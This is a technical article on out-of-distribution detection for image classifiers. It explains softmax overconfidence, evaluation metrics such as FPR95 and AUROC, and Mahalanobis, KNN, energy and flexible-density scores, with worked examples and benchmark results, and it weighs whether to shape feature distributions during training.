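# Training a classifier's features to follow a chosen distribution for out-of-distribution detection

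## The detection task and how success is measured

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model resembles its training data. It matters most for classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A network trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will put a photograph of a house number into one of those ten classes, because those are its only possible outputs. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or another system can handle them.

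Many detectors fit a statistical distribution to the internal features of a trained network and flag any input whose features have low probability density under that distribution. This works poorly when the features do not have the shape that the distribution assumes. One response is to train the network so that its features follow a chosen distribution, usually a mixture of Gaussians or a set of clusters on a sphere. It is still unclear whether this detects out-of-distribution inputs better than applying a good detection score to an ordinary network.

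### What a classifier does with an unfamiliar input

An image classifier works in two stages. Most of its layers turn the image into features, a vector of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. A last linear layer turns the features into logits, one raw score $f_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities (67%, 24% and 9%) as logits of −8, −9 and −10. Weak evidence for every class therefore cannot produce a low probability for every class. Training makes this worse. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class of a training image. It falls as $p_y$ approaches 1, so minimizing it pushes the classifier towards confidence on the training images, and it has no term for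 any other kind of input.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The probability the network gave its predicted class averaged 91% on the noise.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this overconfidence can get arbitrarily close to certainty in networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between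 the largest logit and the others grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the top probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every starting input, under the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in that region.

Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not apply directly to real images, and tests on ordinary photographs give more relevant evidence. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The network's highest class probability averaged 98.0% on test images from those classes, 84.2% on house numbers and 86.0% on objects from the CIFAR-100 dataset. Every prediction on the house numbers was wrong despite the 84.2% average, because none of the ten classes includes house numbers.

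The averages do differ, though, and Hendrycks and Gimpel built their baseline on that difference. They used the top probability, called the maximum softmax probability, only to rank inputs. Newer scores are still expected to outperform this baseline.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different one. In the standard tests, they belong to classes absent from training, so none of the classifier's labels is correct for them. A blurred photograph of a dog differs from the sharp photographs in the training set, but "dog" is still the correct label. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count such images as ID in *OpenOOD v1.5*, the most widely used benchmark suite in the field, and they found that current detectors tend to flag them as OOD.

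OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. The first version of that benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), calls a dataset near-OOD if it differs from the training data only in meaning, and far-OOD if it also differs plainly in style or domain. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the everyday objects of CIFAR-100 are near-OOD and images of house numbers are far-OOD. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet because most photographs resemble at least one of its thousand classes. Zhang and colleagues grouped the ImageNet OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on each, so the near-OOD label there partly reflects how hard a dataset is to detect.

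### The threshold rule, and density as a score

A detector gives each input $x$ a score $S(x)$, higher for more familiar inputs. It accepts the input if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and flags it otherwise. Practitioners usually choose the threshold $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID data passes. This requires no OOD data, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what unfamiliar inputs a deployed system will meet. The detector will wrongly flag about 5% of ID inputs, but the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts depends on how well $S$ separates them from ID inputs.

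A natural choice for $S$ is the density $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ of the training distribution, which is high where training data are common and low where they are rare. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (Morteza and Li, 2021) defines the ideal detector as one that thresholds this density. One reason to do so is that, of all the regions that hold 95% of the ID data, the region of highest density has the smallest volume and so leaves the least room for anything else. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) takes this smallest-volume property as the basis of the approach.

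A second reason comes from the theory of statistical tests. If both densities were known, no score would catch more OOD inputs at any given rate of false alarms than the ratio $p_{\text{in}}(x)/p_{\text{out}}(x)$, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains. However, $p_{\text{out}}$ is unknown. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space, $p_{\text{out}}$ is constant and the ratio ranks inputs exactly as $p_{\text{in}}$ does. This is a strong assumption that real OOD images need not satisfy.

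A one-dimensional example from Morteza and Li shows that a classifier can be confident where data are rare. Two equally common classes follow normal distributions with means 2 and −2 and variance 1, so the probability that a point $x$ belongs to the first class is $1/(1+e^{-4x})$. At $x=2$, the centre of that class, this probability is 99.97%. At $x=6$ it is even closer to 100%, although the density is about 3,000 times lower than at $x=2$. At $x=0$, midway between the classes, the probability is only 50%, but the density is about 800 times higher than at $x=6$. A detector that thresholds confidence would therefore reject $x=0$ and keep $x=6$.

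### The Gaussian and the von Mises-Fisher distribution

To use density as a score one needs a formula for it, and two formulas recur. The multivariate Gaussian extends the bell curve to vectors. For a feature vector $z$ with $d$ entries, its density is

$$p(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^d |\Sigma|}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how widely the features spread in each direction and how they vary together. Suppose the spread (standard deviation) is 3 along one axis and 1 along another, with no correlation between them. A point 3 units from the mean along the first axis is then exactly as typical as a point 1 unit away along the second. The expression $(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$ does this rescaling, and it is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which serves as a detection score in its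 own right. A Gaussian mixture gives each class its own Gaussian and averages the densities, with weights equal to the class frequencies.

Some methods rescale every feature vector to length one, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. The counterpart of the Gaussian there is the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution:

$$p(z) = Z_d(\kappa)\, \exp(\kappa\, \mu^\top z)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean direction, also of length one, and $\mu^\top z$ is the cosine of the angle between $z$ and $\mu$. The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. The concentration $\kappa$ sets how tightly points gather around $\mu$. On a globe with $\mu$ at the north pole, the points cover the surface evenly at $\kappa = 0$. At $\kappa = 10$ about 95% of them lie within 46 degrees of the pole, and at $\kappa = 100$ within 14 degrees.

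These angles hold only for an ordinary globe, because the spread for a given $\kappa$ depends on the dimension. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses features with 128 entries, and a sphere in 128 dimensions has nearly all its surface close to the equator. With $\kappa = 10$, a typical point on that sphere is roughly 86 degrees from the mean direction, only slightly closer than the 90 degrees of an even spread.

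Supervised contrastive training, a common alternative to cross-entropy, also produces features of length one. Its loss compares the images in a training batch, pulling together the features of images from the same class and pushing apart those of images from different classes.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Two metrics summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD inputs. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting one half. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

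Take ten ID inputs and ten OOD inputs with these invented scores:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| OOD score | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| ID scores above that OOD score | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

FPR95 requires accepting at least 95% of ID inputs. Nine of the ten would be only 90%, so the threshold must be 0.55, the lowest ID score. Five of the ten OOD inputs score at least 0.55, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input scores higher. The counts in the bottom row add up to 88 out of 100 pairs, so AUROC is 88%.

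FPR95 is much more sensitive than AUROC to a few ID inputs with low scores. Raising the lowest ID score from 0.55 to 0.71 lowers FPR95 from 50% to 20% but raises AUROC only from 88% to 91%. Real test sets are far larger, but FPR95 still depends on the least typical ID inputs, so a method can have a fairly high AUROC and a poor FPR95. On CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues report an average AUROC of 90.9% for the maximum softmax probability and an FPR95 of 57.7%, which means that more than half of the OOD images were accepted as ID.

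AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier was 91% confident on noise but still separated it from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because most of the digits scored higher.

Published FPR95 figures are not always comparable because papers differ on which class they treat as positive. Ming and colleagues use ID, which gives the definition above. Zhang and colleagues use OOD, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. The choice doesn't affect AUROC, but it changes FPR95 on the toy scores from 50% to 60%.

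Neither number depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 50% receives 1,000 inputs, ten of them OOD. It flags about 50 familiar inputs and five OOD ones, so about nine in ten alarms are false. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the mix of inputs.

### The usual test datasets

Experiments take one dataset as ID and several unrelated ones as OOD. The small-scale tests use CIFAR-10 (10 classes) or CIFAR-100 (100 classes), each with 50,000 small colour images for training and 10,000 for testing. Ming and colleagues test against SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns) and three collections of mostly scenes (Places365, LSUN and iSUN). The large-scale tests use ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its near-OOD sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000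 images from 980 other classes of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-OOD sets are iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied images from the Open Images collection). *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) keeps this grouping and adds even more distant images, such as handwritten digits.

The choice of test set affects the results considerably. Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 76.0% on the near-OOD sets and 85.2% on the far-OOD sets, using the maximum softmax probability on an ImageNet network. When they added corrupted, restyled and resampled ImageNet pictures to the ID test data, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than ten points for most detectors. They left out a resized version of LSUN because its images contain visible artefacts that make detection trivial. Morteza and Li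 include that version in their averages.

Zhang and colleagues place SVHN, Textures and Places365 in the far-OOD group for both CIFAR datasets and note that most OOD datasets in the literature belong there too. A low average FPR95 on the usual CIFAR tests is therefore weak evidence that a detector can detect unfamiliar classes that look like the training classes.

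## Scoring a finished classifier from stored feature statistics

A post-hoc score is a detection score computed on a finished network without retraining it. The Mahalanobis score is the best-known one that assumes a particular distribution. It models the features of each class as a Gaussian, with a covariance matrix shared by all classes, and flags inputs whose features lie far from every class mean. The features of many networks do not fit this model. Shaped training, which pushes the features towards a chosen distribution, is one remedy, but there are others that take less compute.

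### Class means and one shared covariance

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced the score. The original version took features from several layers, slightly perturbed each test image, and combined the layers with a logistic regression. According to *Igeood* (2022), fitting that regression required a validation set containing both ID and OOD examples. Most users have since dropped these additions. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, give the procedure in its simpler form:

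1. Run every training image through the network and record its feature vector $z_i$, taken just before the last layer.
2. Average the vectors of each class $c$ to get the class mean $\mu_c$.
3. Subtract from each vector its own class mean, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences: $\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$.
4. For a test input with features $z$, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and keep the smallest. The score is its negative, $S(z) = -\min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$.
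5. Flag the input if the score falls below the threshold.

Classes share one covariance matrix because a single class rarely has enough images to estimate its own. With 2,048 features, the matrix has about two million distinct entries, and ImageNet has roughly 1,200 training images per class. *Igeood* notes that even the shared matrix often has no inverse. Practitioners then use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores any direction in which the training features do not vary, so the score misses inputs that are unusual only in such a direction.

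Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with four training images in each class. The first class has features (0, 2), (4, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and the second has (0, 8), (4, 8), (2, 7) and (2, 9). The class means are (2, 2) and (2, 8). Each class varies by ±2 horizontally and ±1 vertically around its mean, so the shared covariance has a horizontal variance of 2, a vertical variance of 0.5 and no correlation. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a point to a class mean is the squared horizontal gap between them divided by 2, plus the squared vertical gap divided by 0.5.

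| Test input | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance to first class | To second class | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 3 | 4.5 | 76.5 | −4.5 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 8 | 32 | −8 |

The input at (2, 4) is closer to a class mean by ordinary distance but gets the lower score, because the classes hardly vary vertically. All eight training vectors have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2 from their own class means. In general, the average of this squared distance over the training vectors equals the number of features, so a typical training image in a network with 1,024 features has a squared distance of around 1,024.

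### Subtracting a background distribution

Many of those 1,024 directions may be irrelevant to telling the classes apart. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) splits the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from separate directions, ordered by how much the features vary along them, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. OOD images lay further out than ID images only in the 120 directions of greatest variation. The two sets looked alike in the remaining directions, which still made up much of the total distance and obscured the difference.

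Their relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features regardless of class:

$$\text{RMD}_k(z) = (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k) - (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set, and the score is again the negative of the smallest value over classes. Apart from constants, this is a likelihood ratio that uses the all-class Gaussian in place of the unknown OOD density.

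In the two-class example, the overall mean is (2, 5) and the overall variances are 2 and 9.5. The relative distance of (2, 4) is 8 − 0.1 = 7.9. For (5, 2) it is 4.5 − 5.4 = −0.9, the same as at the first class mean, because both classes have the same horizontal distribution and the horizontal terms cancel. This helps if horizontal variation is irrelevant, but (1000, 2) would also get the same score as the class mean.

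The relative score raised AUROC from 75% to 81% on the CIFAR-100 network and from 53% to 69% on a test with DNA sequences from unseen bacteria. It gave no consistent gain on networks that Ren and colleagues had pretrained on large datasets and then fine-tuned on the ID classes. For example, a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 reached 94.4% with the plain score and 93.1% with the relative one. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) also finds the plain score weak on near-OOD images, but improves it by adjusting the covariance instead.

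Cancelling shared directions can worsen detection when OOD inputs differ clearly from the training data. For one ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Müller and Hein report that the relative score lowers FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6% on near-OOD sets but raises it from 32.2% to 61.2% on far-OOD sets. Averaged over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD sets, FPR95 is 42.5% for the plain score and 41.8% for the relative score.

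### Distance to the nearest training features

The KNN score does not require assuming a distribution for the features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) divide every training feature vector by its length and store the result. They rescale a test input's feature vector the same way, and the input's score is the negative distance from that vector to its $k$-th nearest stored vector. They used validation data to choose $k$ from ten values between 1 and 5,000, selecting 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

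Nearest-neighbour scoring needs memory to store the feature vectors and time to search them. For ImageNet and a network with 2,048 features, the vectors fill about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number, while the class means and shared covariance need about 25 megabytes. The simplest search compares each test input with every stored vector. Sun and colleagues used Faiss, a library for fast nearest-neighbour search, and point out that approximate methods can search billions of vectors in milliseconds.

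On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy, the KNN score had an average FPR95 of 29.2% and the Mahalanobis score 37.9%. The Mahalanobis score did better on three of the five OOD sets, including house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%), but its average was higher because it did much worse on the other two, which are mostly scenes. On Places365 it accepted 83.5% of the OOD images, while KNN accepted 47.8%.

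### The energy score and the density it implies

A third kind of score uses only the logits. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) defines the free energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, usually 1, and the detector flags inputs with high energy. Unlike softmax, the energy depends on the overall level of the logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a score $-E$ of 2.4, and logits of −8, −9 and −10 give −7.6.

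The implied distribution is the Gibbs distribution, $p(x) = e^{-E(x)/T}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the total probability 1. Since $Z$ is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy is the same as ranking them by this density, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains. But ordinary training doesn't force this to be the density of the training data, because adding the same number to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its cross-entropy loss. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) similarly object in *CONJNORM* that, if the classes are equally common, the energy matches the log density only when $e^{f_k/T}$ has the same integral over feature space for every class.

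A comparison with the Gaussian model shows what the energy can miss. If the classes really are equally common Gaussians with a shared covariance, the log density of the features is

$$\log p(z) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(z)} - \tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + \text{constant}, \qquad f_k(z) = \mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$$

These $f_k$ are linear in the features and are logits of a perfect classifier for this data. The second term makes the density fall off far from the origin, but the energy score keeps only the first. A feature vector far out in the direction of some class can therefore get an excellent energy score.

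The energy score performs erratically in practice. In Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, it clearly beats the maximum softmax probability, with an FPR95 of 38.0% against 57.7%. Across Müller and Hein's 44 ImageNet networks, both scores average about 53%, and the energy score ranges from 22.6% on the best network to 95.9% on the worst.

### Testing the two assumptions

The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. The formula above gives some reason to expect this, because a linear last layer would suit such classes perfectly. However, a linear last layer doesn't guarantee features of this form, since classes of many other shapes can have the same linear logits.

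The second assumption matters even if the first is true. Suppose one class has a variance of 0.1 along some direction and another, equally large class has a variance of 0.9. The shared variance is 0.5. A point one unit from the tight class's mean along that direction is 1.4 standard deviations away using the shared variance, but 3.2 using the class's own variance. The detector is therefore too lenient around tight classes and too strict around loose ones.

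Müller and Hein compared two vision transformers using the Mahalanobis score on the near-OOD set NINCO. SwinV2-B, with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, had an FPR95 of 58.2%. The other model, trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of image augmentation and regularization, was less accurate at 84.5% but had an FPR95 of only 31.3%. To find out why, Müller and Hein checked the score's assumptions in several ways.

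Müller and Hein first examined the lengths of the feature vectors. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian have nearly constant length. A standard Gaussian with 1,024 dimensions gives lengths of about 32, with a standard deviation of only 0.7. When Müller and Hein sampled features from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2's features, the lengths barely varied within a class. The lengths of the real features varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. Among the vision transformers they compared, only the augreg model had feature lengths that roughly matched those expected from a Gaussian.

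Quantile plots showed the same pattern. Müller and Hein subtracted the class means from more than a million training features, divided by the standard deviation, and plotted the quantiles along three directions against those of a Gaussian. Gaussian features would fall on a straight line. Features from SwinV2 and DeiT3, another vision transformer, departed strongly from the line at the ends because they had many more extreme values than a Gaussian would. The augreg features stayed close to the line. Sun and colleagues' formal test rejected normality for every class, but the plots also show where the features depart from a Gaussian.

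For the equal-covariance assumption they measured how far the variance of each class departs from the shared variance. With $\Sigma_i$ the covariance of class $i$, the measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\left[(u^\top A u)^2\right], \qquad A = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_i - \Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}$$

averaged over random directions $u$ and over classes. It is zero if all classes have the same covariance. SwinV2 scored 0.26 and DeiT3 0.24, which means that a class's variance in a random direction typically differs from the shared one by about half. The augreg transformer scored 0.05, a typical difference of about 22%.

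Müller and Hein then showed how feature length distorts the Mahalanobis score. On SwinV2, inputs with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. Müller and Hein multiplied only the OOD images' features by a constant. When the features were doubled, the detector caught every OOD image. When they were scaled to about half their length, it accepted all of them, and it still did when they were scaled to zero. This is unexpected for a detector built on tight clusters. It happens because an ordinary ID image already lies at a squared distance of around 1,024 from its class mean, so the threshold has to be large enough that it includes the origin. This probably explains why Mahalanobis detectors sometimes accept plain black or single-colour images, which tend to produce short feature vectors.

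### Dividing features by their length

Müller and Hein's repair, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the test distances. The rescaled features lie on a sphere and so cannot be exactly Gaussian, but their quantile plots move closer to the straight line and their class variances become more alike. For the three networks discussed above, the changes were:

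| Network | Variance mismatch, original | Rescaled | FPR95 on NINCO, original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ViT-B with augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

Rescaling the features improves detection where the assumptions failed and slightly worsens it where they already held. This is good evidence that the poor fit was a cause of the poor detection. However, rescaling also stops feature length from affecting the score, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

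Rescaling lowered the average FPR95 on five OOD sets from 42.5% to 34.9% across all 44 ImageNet networks. It helped all but three of them, a ResNet-50 and two transformers trained with augreg. A ResNet-50 trained with a supervised contrastive loss went from 95.5% to 44.5%, and without it the mean reduction would be about 6.6 points instead of 7.6. Rescaling improved the relative score less, from 41.8% to 38.9%. On the same networks, the KNN score averaged 48.9%, and ViM, a score that combines features with logits, averaged 41.9%. Across eight CIFAR-100 networks, rescaling lowered the average from 52.5% to 44.1%.

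The gain was largest on synthetic noise and plain-colour images. A detector failed one of these 17 tests if it accepted at least 10% of the images. The plain score failed 10 tests on SwinV2 and 14 on a transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions, while the score with rescaled features failed none.

The good behaviour of augreg features depends on how the network is fine-tuned. Another network, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with a different learning rate and augmentations, was slightly more accurate, but its feature lengths varied widely and its average FPR95 with the plain score was 54.2%, against 25.7% for the original. Müller and Hein do not know which part of the recipe makes the features nearly Gaussian. Ordinary training can therefore produce features that suit the Mahalanobis score, but not yet reliably.

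### An adjustable exponent

Dividing by length is one choice among many. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide by a power of the length:

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}$$

The vector keeps its direction, and its length becomes $\|z\|^{1-\beta}$. With $\beta = 0$ the features are unchanged, and with $\beta = 1$ they all have length one, as in Mahalanobis++. Values in between shrink differences in length without removing them. For example, two vectors of lengths 10 and 40 have a length ratio of 4 at $\beta = 0$, 2 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1 at $\beta = 1$. Negative values exaggerate the difference. Janiak and colleagues tried exponents between −2 and 2 and found that the best one for OOD detection varied widely between networks and between OOD sets.

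To choose an exponent without OOD data, they searched for a property of the ID features that predicts detection, and settled on the product of two quantities. The first is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a feature vector. They estimate it from the vector's 50 nearest neighbours. The second is $|s|$, which describes how steeply the within-class variance falls from the direction of greatest variation to the direction of least, measured as the slope of the log variances. Across networks with unmodified features, a lower $m|s|$ was associated with better Mahalanobis detection.

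Within a single network, the curve of $m|s|$ against $\beta$ usually rises to a peak and falls again, and the good exponents tend to lie near the peak. For some networks the curve has a trough, and the good exponents lie there. So instead of minimizing $m|s|$, Janiak and colleagues average its values at the two ends of the $\beta$ range and choose the $\beta$ in between whose value is furthest from that average, in either direction. They try to explain this rule of thumb through the variance of the log distances among ID inputs, but a formula fitted to each network from $m$, $s$ and one further property of the variances tracked that quantity only loosely, with a median rank correlation of 0.54.

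Their FPR95 results, in percent and averaged over five ImageNet OOD sets, include the following:

| | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 1$ | Chosen $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2 | 40.2 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| ViT-B with augreg | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-B pretrained with CLIP (In12k) | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |
| EVA02-L | 37.0 | 37.8 | 40.2 |
| Average, main comparison (12 networks) | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| Average, full comparison (21 networks) | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
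| Relative score, 12 networks | 37.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Relative score, 21 networks | 38.3 | 37.5 | 37.3 |

The rule is useful for the augreg transformer, where it avoids the harm that full rescaling does. Elsewhere the gains over $\beta = 1$ are small, and most of the available improvement comes from dividing by length, whatever the exponent. In the full comparison, the chosen exponent beat both fixed values on 10 of the 21 networks, tied with the better one on four and was worse than at least one of them on seven.

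### Keeping the features and fitting a more flexible density

Instead of changing the features to suit a Gaussian, one can fit them with a density that has fewer restrictions. Peng and colleagues do this with exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the gamma distribution. Each member corresponds to a way of measuring distance from the mean, known as a Bregman divergence:

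$$d_\varphi(z, \mu) = \varphi(z) - \varphi(\mu) - (z-\mu)^\top \nabla\varphi(\mu)$$

The Bregman divergence $d_\varphi$ is the gap at $z$ between a convex function $\varphi$ and its tangent at $\mu$. If $\varphi(z)$ is half the squared length of $z$, the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance between $z$ and $\mu$, and $e^{-d_\varphi}$ is a Gaussian with equal spread in all directions. A general quadratic $\varphi$ gives the Mahalanobis distance.

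ConjNorm uses $\varphi(z) = \frac{1}{2}\|z\|_q^2$, where $\|z\|_q = (\sum_i |z_i|^q)^{1/q}$ and $q = p/(p-1)$, and searches for the best $p$. Setting $p = 2$ gives the Gaussian case. The best results on CIFAR came with $p$ between 2 and 3, so $q$ was between 1.5 and 2. When the mean is zero, a $q$ below 2 gives more weight to a deviation spread over many features than to one of the same Euclidean length in a single feature.

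The density also needs a normalizing constant for each class, the integral of $e^{-d_\varphi}$ over feature space. Peng and colleagues estimate it by averaging over a random tenth of the training features. Their argument that the estimate is unbiased is doubtful, because the average favours regions where training features are dense. They also treat a factor as constant that generally varies with $z$ outside the Gaussian case. ConjNorm is therefore better judged by its results than as an exact density.

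ConjNorm's results are strong on the usual tests. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its average FPR95 was 28.3%, against 41.5% for KNN and 55.4% for the Mahalanobis score. On ImageNet with MobileNetV2, a small network, the three methods had FPR95s of 37.0%, 45.3% and 63.6%. The CIFAR average includes the resized LSUN images, which are easy to detect. On the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, ConjNorm accepted 84.9% of OOD images and KNN 83.3%, so the more flexible density did not help with unfamiliar classes that resemble the training classes. Peng and colleagues did not compare ConjNorm with Mahalanobis++, which appeared later.

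Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, go further and assume no formula for the density. They fit a diffusion model to the features of a frozen network. Such a model learns to turn random noise into data by removing the noise in small steps, and it also defines a smooth path from any feature vector $z(0)$ to a noise vector $z(1)$. The density of the noise is known, so the density of the features follows:

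$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_1(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla \cdot f(z(t), t)\, dt$$

Here $f$ is the velocity along the path, and its divergence $\nabla \cdot f$ measures how fast neighbouring paths spread apart. The computation is modest because feature vectors are much smaller than images. Training took about 12 minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the model then scored 1,500 feature vectors per second. Using features also improves accuracy. A diffusion model trained directly on CIFAR-10 images assigned a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, but this problem largely disappeared when Ding and colleagues modelled ResNet-18 features instead.

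They tested a version that also receives the predicted class, using six ImageNet classifiers and four OOD sets. The average FPR95, in percent, was:

| Network | Mahalanobis | KNN | Diffusion model with class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 19.5 | 39.2 | 17.1 |
| Swin | 40.4 | 38.7 | 42.1 |
| DeiT | 73.2 | 72.2 | 77.9 |
| RepVGG | 59.4 | 51.8 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-50d | 55.7 | 48.3 | 66.2 |
| BiT | 53.3 | 53.9 | 57.7 |

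The diffusion model was the best of the three on the ViT and the worst on each of the other five. Ren and colleagues got similar results with normalizing flows, another family of flexible density models. A flow fitted to CIFAR-100 features gave an AUROC of 76.1%, barely above the 74.9% of the plain Mahalanobis score. Subtracting a background flow raised it to 78.3%, but the relative score reached 81.0% with two sets of Gaussians.

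Ding and colleagues suggest that the convolutional networks in their test (RepVGG, ResNet-50d and BiT) did poorly because they have 2,048 or more features, which makes the density harder to learn. They also found that diffusion models trained on features from the self-supervised network DINOv2 detected OOD inputs better when they fit the ID data better. But the number of features cannot be the whole explanation, because the DeiT had the highest error rate in the test and the ViT had the lowest, though both have 768 features.

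## Deciding whether to choose the feature distribution in training

Rescaling the features and fitting them with a flexible density both start from whatever features a classifier happens to have learned. In *Learning to Shape In-distribution Feature Space for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue for shaping the features in training instead, roughly as follows:

1. A good detection score ranks inputs by their density under the ID distribution.
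2. Nobody knows the density of an ordinary network's features.
3. Detectors therefore assume a form for it, and the assumed form often fails.
4. Training can make a chosen form true.
5. A score that uses the chosen form then needs no assumption about the features.

The method still assumes a Gaussian or vMF form, so their description of the result as detection in an "assumption-free manner" goes too far. The assumption now enters during training, where a loss can enforce it, whereas a user with a finished network can only hope that it holds. This is an advantage, but the loss covers only training images, and a detector has to work on images from elsewhere.

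### What ordinary training leaves open

The argument is mostly right about ordinary networks. However, the augreg transformer had nearly Gaussian features without any shaping, and KNN scores and diffusion models don't need a formula for the density.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that ordinary training drives the data away from the density implied by the energy score. They start from the log probability of the correct class $y$:

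$$\log p_y = f_y - \log \sum_k e^{f_k}$$

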